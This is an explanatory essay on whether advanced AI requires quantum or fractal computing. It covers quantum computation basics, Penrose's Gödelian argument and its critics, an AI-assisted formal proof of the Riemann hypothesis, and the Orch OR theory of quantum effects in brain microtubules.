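# Does advanced AI need quantum or fractal computing?

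## What a quantum computer is, and three meanings of "AI needs one"

A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of physical systems such as trapped ions or superconducting circuits. Yuri Manin, Richard Feynman and Paul Benioff proposed such machines in the early 1980s. Interest grew sharply in 1994, when Peter Shor found a quantum method for splitting large numbers into their prime factors far faster than any known method for an ordinary computer. A quantum computer large enough to run Shor's method on the numbers used in encryption could break much of the encryption in common use.

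Artificial intelligence developed separately from quantum computing, on ordinary digital machines called classical computers. Recently people have begun to connect the two. The physicist Orzel (2025), in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, reports hearing the question "Don't we need quantum computers to make AI work?" Some writers argue that building a machine with the general intelligence of a person requires quantum hardware, or hardware with a fractal structure, whose parts resemble the whole at many scales. Whether they are right depends on what a quantum computer can do and on what "need" means.

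### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit, the unit of a quantum computer, consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, and their squared sizes add up to 1. Measuring a qubit gives only a 0 or a 1, not the amplitudes. The probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. The measurement also replaces the qubit's original state with the state matching the result.

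A qubit differs from a tossed coin because its amplitudes can have minus signs. An operation called the Hadamard gate takes a qubit from the state 0 to an even combination of 0 and 1, with both amplitudes equal to 1/√2. Measuring the qubit at this point gives a random result. But if we apply the same gate again without measuring, the qubit returns to 0 with certainty, whereas a second coin toss can't reliably undo the first. This happens because the two contributions to the amplitude of 1 have opposite signs and cancel, which is called interference. *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics* describes the basic idea of quantum computation as using interference "to amplify the correct outcomes and to suppress the incorrect outcomes".

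Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. That is enough for a complete, if tiny, quantum algorithm. David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa published the general version in 1992, and the Amsterdam computer scientist de Wolf (2019), in *Quantum Computing*, a set of lecture notes last revised in August 2026, works through it. Suppose a memory holds four bits, and either all four are equal or exactly two of them are 1. The task is to find out which, with as few reads of the memory as possible. Each read is a query, and computer scientists call the component that answers it an oracle. A classical program that must never be wrong may need three queries, since two reads that both return 0 leave the matter open. The quantum algorithm needs one. It puts the two qubits into an even combination of all four addresses, and a single query then flips the sign of the amplitude at every address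 that holds a 1. A last round of Hadamard gates recombines the amplitudes. With the bits 0, 1, 1, 0 in memory, the amplitudes run as follows:

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hadamard gate on each qubit | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| One query | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| Hadamard gate on each qubit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final amplitude of 00 is half the sum of the four amplitudes in the row above it. Here the sum is zero, so a measurement never returns 00. If all four bits had been 0, the query would not have changed any signs, the sum would have been 2, and the measurement would have returned 00 every time. One measurement is therefore enough to answer the question, though it doesn't reveal the value of any individual bit.

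The speed-up is real, but it is large only if no error at all is acceptable. A classical program that is allowed an occasional error can compare the bits at a few random pairs of positions and almost always get the right answer, however large the memory is.

### Why it does not try every answer at once

Each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ of them, or about 1.1 million billion for fifty qubits. In general, the amplitudes can't be split into a separate description of each qubit. For example, two qubits can be in a state with amplitude 1/√2 on both 00 and 11, and zero on 01 and 10. Measuring the first qubit then fixes the result for the second. Physicists call such qubits entangled.

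A quantum computer with n qubits can apply a function once to a combination of all 2ⁿ inputs, which is about a million billion inputs for fifty qubits. The resulting state contains the function's value for every input, but measuring it returns only one input, picked at random, with its value, and the rest is lost. A laptop can do the same by picking an input at random and computing the function's value. More generally, n qubits can carry at most n bits of retrievable information (2n if sender and receiver already share entangled qubits), a limit Alexander Holevo proved in 1973.

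De Wolf points out that an arbitrary probability distribution over n coins also takes about 2ⁿ numbers to write down, but shaking a box of coins doesn't search through all the possible outcomes. To do better than the coins, a quantum algorithm must use interference, which the coins lack, to make wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce each other. This requires some structure in the problem. Orzel makes the same point about everyday software, explaining that a quantum computer could run a simple video game but would go through the same steps as a classical machine, far more slowly.

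### Physical qubits, logical qubits and fault tolerance

All of this assumes that the qubits and gates work without errors. Real qubits interact with their surroundings and lose their quantum behaviour, a process called decoherence, and the gates that act on them are slightly inaccurate. Over a long calculation, these errors would build up and make the result useless.

Classical engineers deal with errors through redundancy, for example by storing a bit three times and taking the majority value. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the majority is wrong less than 0.03% of the time. This method doesn't work directly for qubits because quantum mechanics does not permit copying an unknown state, errors come in a continuous range of sizes, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the state it held. In 1995, Shor found a way around all three obstacles. His scheme spreads the state of one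 qubit over nine, then uses six helper qubits to record where an error occurred and what kind it was. Measuring only the helpers reveals the error without disturbing the stored state. It also forces a small, ill-defined error to become either a definite flip, which another gate can undo, or no error at all.

The nine error-prone devices in such a scheme are called physical qubits, and the single protected qubit they jointly encode is called a logical qubit. Extra helpers and gates create more places for errors to occur, so the scheme helps only if the hardware is good enough to begin with. By the threshold theorem, if the error rate per operation is below a certain threshold and errors on different qubits are mostly independent, layers of correction can suppress errors faster than they build up, for a calculation of any length. A machine that works this way is fault-tolerant. The threshold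 depends on the code and the kind of noise. De Wolf puts the best rigorous lower bounds at around 0.1%, with numerical evidence that a few percent might be low enough. De Wolf sees no fundamental obstacle to building such machines at scale but calls it "an extremely hard engineering problem", and so far laboratories have run only small fault-tolerant calculations.

One operation on a logical qubit requires many operations on physical qubits, so a quantum speed-up for AI has to be large enough to outweigh that overhead.

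### The same functions at different costs

A quantum computer can do whatever a classical computer can, because a reversible version of classical logic works on qubits too. The reverse is also true. To predict the result of a quantum calculation, a classical program can follow every sequence of intermediate states that leads from the input to a given output, multiply the contributions of the gates along each sequence, and add up the products. It needs only a modest amount of memory, because it can work through the sequences one at a time and reuse the same space. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the size of the calculation, and so does the time needed to work through them.

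Quantum and classical computers therefore compute the same functions. If no classical program can solve a problem even in principle, no quantum computer can solve it either. One example is the halting problem, which is to decide for an arbitrary program whether it will ever stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* (2006) describes a proposal by Tien Kieu to solve an equivalent problem by slowly deforming a quantum system, and notes that critics have called the device unphysical. The proposal does not concern the quantum computers that laboratories are building.

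The difference between the two kinds of machine is thus one of cost, and cost can mean several things.

The familiar meaning concerns time. The number of steps Shor's algorithm takes to factor an integer grows only as a power of the integer's length, while for every known classical method it grows much faster. This is strong evidence that quantum computers are faster, but not proof, because nobody has shown that no fast classical method exists. A proof that they are faster in this sense would also settle a question about classical computing that has been open since the 1960s.

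Quantum computers provably need fewer queries than classical computers for some problems. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can find one marked entry among a million with on the order of a thousand queries, where a classical search needs on the order of a million. Later work showed that no quantum algorithm can improve on this square-root saving. *Quantum Computation Beyond the Circuit Model* (2008) describes savings in queries as rigorously established and savings in steps as only convincingly established. But a query count leaves out the work of building and running the oracle, and there may be a classical shortcut if a programmer can look inside it.

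The quantum advantage in memory is less well known. *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes problems in which data arrive too fast and in too great a volume to store, and a quantum computer can solve them with exponentially less memory than a classical one. Because Holevo's limit still applies, the few qubits can yield answers to certain questions about the data, but not the data themselves.

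The last resource is samples, the number of examples or experiments a learner needs. When the object of study is itself a quantum system, a classical learner must measure each specimen and record the result. A quantum learner can store several specimens unmeasured and process them together. Huang and colleagues report that, for some tasks, this exponentially reduces the number of experiments needed. Nearly all the known quantum advantages in learning and sensing follow from the laws of physics, without relying on unproved conjectures about computational difficulty.

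### What a neural network computes

Present-day AI systems are neural networks running on classical chips, and most of what those chips do is multiply matrices. A network turns its input, such as a piece of text, into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies that list by a large table of stored numbers, called weights, applies a simple function to each result, and passes the new list on. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights and needs about a million multiplications and as many additions. Training runs the network on example data, compares its output with the desired one, works backwards through the layers (with more matrix multiplications) to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. This process is repeated many times. Graphics processors suit the job because they do thousands of these small calculations in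 parallel. Orzel observes that quantum mechanics is also largely linear algebra, the mathematics of such tables, but it is far from clear that quantum computers speed up the kind that neural networks use.

### Impossible, unaffordable or helped

With that in place, "AI needs a quantum computer" comes apart into three claims.

One meaning is that advanced AI is impossible on classical hardware, however much time and memory it has. Evidence for this would have to identify something that intelligence requires but no step-by-step procedure can produce, and a physical process that does produce it. A standard quantum computer could not produce it, because it computes nothing that a classical computer cannot. A quantum argument for impossibility therefore needs new physics as well as new hardware. A classical machine that produced the missing ingredient would refute the claim, and a computable account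 of how brains produce it would seriously weaken the claim. The failure of today's programs at some task is very weak evidence, because they may lack only time, data or a better design.

The claim that advanced AI is unaffordable without quantum hardware is more modest. It means that classical programs for advanced AI exist in principle but would cost more to run than anyone could pay, while quantum machines would make them affordable. Factoring is an example of good evidence for this kind of claim, because a fast quantum algorithm is known and decades of attempts to find a fast classical one have failed. For AI, the hard problem must also be one that an intelligent system has to solve. Showing that the problem is hard for classical machines isn't enough, because it may be hard for quantum ones too. De Wolf notes that computer scientists generally doubt that quantum computers can efficiently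 solve the large family of scheduling, routing and logic problems known as NP-complete. The clearest evidence against the claim is a classical system that already does the work at a price someone is paying.

Last, quantum computers might merely help. Judging this requires comparing the total time and resources the quantum method needs, including error correction and loading the data, with those of the best classical method for a task that people want done. Huang and colleagues propose five tests for an ideal advantage: solid theory predicts it, it holds for typical cases as well as contrived ones, it survives noise, the output can be checked efficiently, and it is useful to someone who doesn't care how the machine works. They also describe how several celebrated speed-ups for machine learning shrank or vanished once researchers looked harder for classical alternatives, so an advantage over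 the current best classical method may not last.

Any advantage also depends on the kind of data. *Quantum machine learning* (Žunkovič, 2025) sorts the field by whether the data and the processor are classical or quantum. The strong results on samples concern quantum data, whereas text and photographs are classical. Quantum systems also have drawbacks. *Quantum AGI* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) points out that engineers could not copy or freely inspect a system whose knowledge is held in an unknown quantum state, although they routinely do both with classical networks. Even a large benefit would not amount to a need. A quantum computer that halved the cost of training a network would be valuable, but the network would still be possible, and very likely affordable, without it.

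## Penrose's argument that human understanding cannot be computed

The best-known argument that classical computers can never match human intelligence comes from mathematical logic. The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, based it on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and added a claim about physics.

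Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules so precise that a machine could apply them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". The system can't prove it, so the sentence is true. Lucas reasoned that every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is such a sentence that it can't produce as true. He argued that we can see that the sentence is true, so no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

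### A procedure applied to itself

Lucas (2003) admitted in a retrospective under the same title that a related theorem of Alan Turing's is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. Penrose used this theorem in *Shadows of the Mind*. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A program that searches for an odd number equal to the sum of two even numbers will run forever, because the sum of two even numbers is always even. For many other programs, nobody knows whether they will ever stop.

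Imagine numbering every program that takes a whole number as its input, and write C(q,n) for program q running on the number n. Let A be a procedure for showing that computations never stop. Given q and n, it is allowed to stop only if C(q,n) runs forever. If A always keeps to this rule, it is sound. A sound procedure may miss cases by running on without reaching a verdict, but it never reaches a wrong one. Suppose also that A contains every method mathematicians have for recognising computations that never stop. The argument, which the Stanford logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, restates exactly, then goes like this:

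1. Give A the same number twice. A(n,n) depends on only one number, so it is itself one of the numbered programs. Call it program k. Then A(n,n) and C(k,n) are the same computation, whatever n is.
2. Now let n be k. A(k,k) and C(k,k) are the same computation.
3. If A(k,k) stopped, C(k,k) would never stop, because A is sound. But a single computation can't both stop and run forever, so A(k,k) never stops.
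4. C(k,k) therefore never stops either. A can't establish this, because A establishes things only by stopping.

Anyone who follows these steps seems to know something about C(k,k) that A can't establish, although we assumed that A contains all our methods. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

Feferman found several logical mistakes in the book's account of Gödel, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger property, but thought that correcting them would not change the main argument. The main dispute is about the word "knowably". The four steps prove that *if* A is sound, C(k,k) never stops. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument, that a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that C(k,k) never stops, a person has to know that A is sound, which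 is unlikely if A is very complicated. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts Penrose's conclusion as worded but sees no threat to AI in it, because we may be running a sound procedure that we can't recognise as sound.

### Whether mathematicians are sound, and could know it

Mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege tried to base arithmetic on a theory of sets that turned out to be inconsistent, and Alfred Kempe published a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem. If human methods sometimes lead people to accept false statements, the third step of the argument fails, and a computer with the same weakness could do what people do.

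Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, answers that such errors are correctable. He says his argument concerns an ideal, what people could establish in principle, and that anyone who thinks mathematical reasoning is unsound even as an ideal must also give up most of science. Chalmers agrees, because he thinks it would be odd if our ability to see the truth of Gödel's sentences depended on our being unsound. But the appeal to an ideal weakens what the argument implies for AI. Penrose allows that it may seem reasonable to suppose that actual mathematicians are computational while the ideal they strive for is not, and objects only that this leaves unexplained how they recognise the ideal. An AI system that matched actual mathematicians, including their mistakes, would still count as advanced.

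Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas had shown at most that if I am a machine, I can't know which one. Chalmers develops this point. Introspection won't reveal which formal system a person is. A brain scan might, but that wouldn't help Penrose, because the scan is information from outside the system. Gödel's theorem prevents a system from proving its own consistency by its own means, but doesn't prevent it from learning about its consistency from an outside source.

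In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose had tried to close this gap by arguing that the system must consist of axioms and rules, each simple enough to check, since mathematicians wouldn't rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that a program needn't look like that. Logicians can rewrite any program that accepts true statements as a list of axioms and rules, but a single "rule" may then be about as complicated as the original program. One of his examples in 1995 was neural networks. Even today, engineers who have a copy of every weight in a network they trained can't tell by inspection whether its mathematical judgements are sound.

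Penrose also replies that an unknowable algorithm must have come from somewhere. Our remote ancestors gained nothing from advanced set theory, so there was no selection pressure for a special algorithm to do it. Natural selection more likely favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computational. If engineers built the algorithm instead, they would know the procedures that produced it, however complicated the result, and from those procedures they could construct the corresponding formal system.

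The argument about evolution assumes that a computable process aimed at something general can't produce advanced mathematics as a by-product. Language models are a counterexample. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, notes that they discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people, though nobody built that ability in. It came from the same training on text that lets them talk about Pokémon and plate tectonics. Engineers who know how a system came about can identify which formal system it is, but that knowledge doesn't show that the system is sound.

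Lucas and Penrose also assume that the procedure stays fixed throughout. A mathematician who accepts a system F can add its Gödel sentence as a new axiom, which gives a stronger system with a new Gödel sentence, and so on. A program can do this too. Turing showed in 1939 that continuing the series through infinitely many stages, and then further, can reach every true statement of the form "this computation never stops". Feferman confirms that Penrose is right that no mechanical procedure can carry this out for all the stages, but there is no evidence that people can either. Chalmers suggests that human judgement may fail at the stage that is slightly too complex for us.

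Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes, he held that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that are absolutely unsolvable. The theorem doesn't settle which. The logician George Boolos questioned even this conclusion, because he thought it far from obvious what it means to call a mind a finite machine. Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen his view.

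### The argument of 1994

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and judge it sound. Chalmers thinks it is much more interesting than the first and complains that Penrose buried it late in a chapter.

Suppose that some formal system F captures all my methods of proof, or "I am F" for short. I trust my methods, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too. Its Gödel sentence is therefore true, and by Gödel's theorem F′ can't prove it. But I have just worked out that the sentence is true using only my methods and the assumption that I am F, which are exactly what F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

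Chalmers replies that the contradiction comes from my certainty that I am sound, not from the supposition that I am F. That certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a computer. Gödel's method can be used to construct a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would believe both that I believed it and that I didn't, so I would be inconsistent. Since I am certain that I am consistent, I conclude that I don't believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so I now believe G and am inconsistent.

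Penrose answers by limiting the reasoner to asserting that particular computations never stop. Chalmers's sentence G is not a statement of that kind, so it can't produce a contradiction. To show that the reasoner can then safely trust itself, Penrose imagines a being that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This being can believe in its own reliability without contradiction.

The example works, but the being in it is not a computer, since its assertions would solve the halting problem. Nobody has shown that people resemble this being. A computer could be reliable and have good evidence of its reliability, as long as it didn't use that reliability as a step in its proofs. Mathematicians may well be in the same position. They trust their methods because those methods have held up, and after Frege they know that trust can be misplaced. Sarma (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*,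 quotes Daryl McCullough, another of the critics in *Psyche*, who similarly says Penrose's argument shows a limit on how far anyone can reason about their own reasoning and doesn't put computers at a disadvantage to people.

### Why a quantum computer would fail too

If Penrose were right, a quantum computer couldn't reproduce human understanding either. It can compute only what a classical computer can, so a quantum version of A would have its own program k that never stops and that it can't certify.

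Penrose therefore looks for new physics. He expects a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity to be non-computable, and admits that he is at a disadvantage because nobody has discovered it yet. It would change quantum theory as deeply as Einstein changed Newton's theory of gravity. Something that no program can calculate would help determine which of several combined quantum states becomes the actual one, which present theory leaves to chance alone. The brain would make use of this, and Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it does so inside neurons. Penrose calls his reasons for expecting the theory to be non-computable "admittedly far from conclusive".

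Even simple non-computable physics would not be enough. If a device could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, programs that consulted it could do things no computer can, but the four steps would still produce a truth that they can't certify. The same would happen with a more powerful device that solved the halting problem for those programs, and with each stronger device after that. Penrose accepts this and infers that the missing theory must lie beyond the whole series, so that understanding is "something very mysterious". But since the argument rules out one precisely specified mechanism after another, however powerful, it seems more natural to conclude that it probably doesn't reveal a weakness peculiar to computers.

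The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different difficulty. A person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, so some program could reproduce all of it from a stored list. Penrose replies that a list covering every possible conversation would be exponentially larger than anything a person stores, and that whoever compiled it would need to understand the answers. This is reasonable, but it shows only that using such a list is impractical. A compact program might still be able to learn to find the answers.

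### What AI's mathematics shows

In the 1996 reply, Penrose also predicted that a computer without genuine understanding would in most cases "eventually be found out, when subjected to sensitive enough questioning". He didn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold the kind of fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation he had written for an imaginary robot in *Shadows of the Mind*. Language models now hold such conversations every day. Aaronson thinks that AI systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that Penrose is wrong to claim that Gödel's theorem rules out AI.

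The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules.

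The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's mathematical library. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) reports that a further check of nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems found no errors. In 1995 Feferman had written that people can check a finished proof "mechanically, in principle, but not in practice".

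The Riemann hypothesis is also the kind of statement Penrose's argument is about. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it is equivalent to an inequality about the sum of a number's divisors. A program could test that inequality on one number after another, starting from 5,041, and stop at the first clear failure. The hypothesis is true if and only if this program never stops. People had failed to establish that it never stops for more than 160 years.

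None of this conflicts with Gödel's theorem. Everything Lean accepts follows from its rules and three standard axioms, so if Lean is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, but according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, that guarantee is relative to set theory. Confidence in one system therefore rests on trust in another, and the same is true for human logicians who vouch for a formal system. No list of theorems proved by machines could refute the claim that every sound machine fails to prove some truth. But people miss truths too, so the claim by itself doesn't show that AI is inferior to them.

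The understanding behind the result can't have come entirely from Alpöge, though a defender of Penrose might say it did because Alpöge chose the direction of the work. Maier reports that Alpöge credits the decisive idea to Claude and hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. Claude did learn from mathematics written by people, and Penrose would be right that a list of correct answers reflects the understanding of whoever compiled it. But this answer couldn't have been on such a list, because no one knew it beforehand.

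The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a different complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof ought to give people insight, and that the AI proofs of 2026 don't. They have a point about the Riemann proof. A version in ordinary prose runs to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein has used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide, and its 22 November version still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. But this complaint doesn't address Penrose's argument, which was about whether a computer could reach such truths at all.

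More recently, in a 2024 conversation posted in 2026 as FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, Penrose explains why he thinks consciousness goes beyond computable physics. A review of his *Shadows of the Mind* in the online magazine Plus Maths notes that the book treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms. Intelligence and consciousness need to be distinguished here, because proving theorems is evidence of what a computer can do but doesn't settle whether it has experiences. Aaronson allows that, for all we know, Penrose could be right that consciousness depends on exotic physics in the brain.

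The Gödelian argument is about performance, specifically which truths a reasoner can establish. Someone who concedes that computers can match people at this may still believe that computers lack experience, but that belief needs other support, because Gödel's theorem no longer gives any reason to think that experience depends on something non-computable. Chalmers doubts that new physics would explain experience anyway, since it is no clearer why a quantum process in a neuron should produce experience than why a computation should.

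## The theory that the brain works as a quantum device

Penrose's missing physics would have to act somewhere in the brain. The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 24 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide that help cells keep their shape. In the mid-1990s they combined their ideas into a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. "Reduction" is the collapse of a quantum combination of states into one of them. "Objective" means that the collapse happens by itself, without a measurement, and "orchestrated" means that structures in the neuron shape the quantum states beforehand. In this theory, each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

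According to *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), people proposed that the brain works as a quantum device partly to distinguish human consciousness from the computation that AI systems perform. If brains are quantum devices, it may seem that machines must also be quantum devices to match us.

### How gravity would end a superposition

The walls of a microtubule consist of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between different shapes. In Orch OR, a tubulin molecule can be in a quantum combination of two shapes, known as a superposition, and so act as a qubit. The two shapes put the protein's atoms in slightly different places. Mass curves space and time in Einstein's theory of gravity, so a superposition of two arrangements of mass is also a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes. Penrose thinks that this is unstable and lasts on average for a time of about

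τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects and equals about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. *On the foundations of quantum theory* (2018) defines E_G as the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. Roughly, if two copies of the object lay exactly on top of each other, E_G is the energy it would take to move them apart to their two positions against their gravitational attraction. A heavier object has a larger E_G and collapses sooner.

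*Implications for cognitive quantum computation and decoherence limits* considers a conscious moment that takes half a second to form. E_G must then be ħ divided by 0.5 seconds, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ electronvolts. Nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, so the calculation counts only nuclei. A carbon nucleus with mass m and radius a, displaced by about its own radius, contributes roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant. With m = 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, that is about 7 × 10⁻²⁹ electronvolts, so the superposition must include about 2 × 10¹³ nuclei. One tubulin molecule has the mass of some 9,000 carbon nuclei, so about two billion tubulins would have to share a single quantum state for half a second.

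Faster collapse requires more tubulins. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) gives a figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins for a conscious moment every 25 milliseconds, which would match a well-known brain rhythm. It also describes a 2014 version of the theory in which collapses happen every ten-millionth of a second. The quantum state then needs to survive only that long, but it must include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, one in ten thousand of all those in the brain. Thoughts and brain rhythms are far slower than this, so Penrose and Hameroff suggested that slow beats between fast oscillations of slightly different frequencies account for the slower timing.

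### How long a quantum state could last in the brain

Gravity can cause the collapse only if nothing else disturbs the superposition first. The brain is warm, wet and full of moving charged particles, and any particle whose motion depends on the superposed object's position will cause decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly this happens.

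Tegmark began with whole neurons. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions rush in through its outer membrane. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, each of those ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. With a million ions exposed to collisions, the superposition would end in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

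For microtubules, Tegmark considered a superposition in which an electrical disturbance, or kink, travelling along the tube is in two places at once. The force on the nearest stray ion depends on where the kink is, which destroys the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second. Because these timescales differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system and that nothing is fundamentally wrong with modelling it as a classical neural network.

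In 2002 Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. They agreed that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, but Orch OR doesn't use them. It doesn't use superposed kinks either. They kept the form of Tegmark's calculation and changed what went into it:

| | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
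| What is superposed | A kink moving along the microtubule | The shape of tubulin molecules |
| Distance between the two positions | At least 24 nanometres | About the size of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less |
| Electrical influence on nearby ions | A net charge of about 1,000 electrons | Tubulin's separated positive and negative charges, which largely cancel, weakened a further tenfold by the surrounding fluid |
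| Time before decoherence | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

They then argued that a gel of the protein actin forms around microtubules and orders the water there, keeping stray ions farther away. This would lengthen the time the quantum state lasts to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second, long enough to matter for thought.

In both calculations, halving the distance between the two positions doubles the survival time, so the smaller distance accounts for about seven of the eight or nine orders of magnitude between the two results. Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark's kink is not part of Orch OR. But their calculation uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin molecule, whereas the theory requires a billion or more in one shared state. Such a state generally decoheres as soon as any part of it leaves a trace in the surroundings, which is why Tegmark divided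 by the number of ions. If the surroundings disturb each tubulin separately, having a billion of them would cut the survival time from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hagan and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of energy might protect the state, as it does in a laser, or that the spiral layout of microtubules might allow quantum error correction, but neither effect has been observed in microtubules.

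Tegmark's critics also objected that his formula gives shorter survival times at lower temperatures, while real quantum states last longer in the cold. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) replies that this objection gets the temperature regime wrong. In any case, brains operate at 37 °C, so a formula that fails near absolute zero could still be accurate for them. A direct measurement would be more informative than either calculation, and *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* was still arguing for one in October 2026.

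### What the experiments have found

Supporters of Orch OR often cite experiments on tryptophan, a component of tubulin that glows under ultraviolet light. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues looked for superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light faster than they could separately. Faster emission leaves less time for the energy to turn into heat, so the molecules should re-emit a larger share of the light they absorb. The researchers shone ultraviolet light on purified pig-brain protein in solution and measured that share. After correcting for light absorbed by other parts of the protein, they found 12.4% for free tryptophan, 10.6% for tubulin in its basic two-part units, and between 15.7% and 19.5% for whole microtubules.

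The increase in yield on assembly is consistent with superradiance, but this interpretation assumes that each tryptophan loses energy as heat at the same rate whatever the size of the structure. If assembly slows that loss, the yield would rise even without superradiance. Babcock and colleagues predicted much stronger effects in bundles like those in nerve fibres, but they only modelled these bundles. Exciting an electron also moves very little mass, so the resulting superposition is not the kind that gravity would collapse in Orch OR.

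In a related experiment, *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023) found that such energy spreads about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Orch OR predicts a reduction, because it holds that anaesthetics end consciousness by disturbing quantum states in microtubules. But even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is 8 nanometres, and the theory needs a quantum state that extends across many neurons.

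Animal experiments test the link with anaesthesia more directly. If anaesthetics work by disrupting microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay unconsciousness. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues injected eight male rats with such a drug and timed how long the rats breathed isoflurane before they stopped turning over when placed on their backs. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average than before the drug. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections had contained it.

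Every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, which is a problem because rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance might explain about 40 of the 69 seconds, and considered this a cautious estimate. But when they left out eight outlying sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the increase was only 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance of that size could account for nearly all of it. Four rats tested without the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, though over about 70 days. A control group given dummy injections on the same schedule would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

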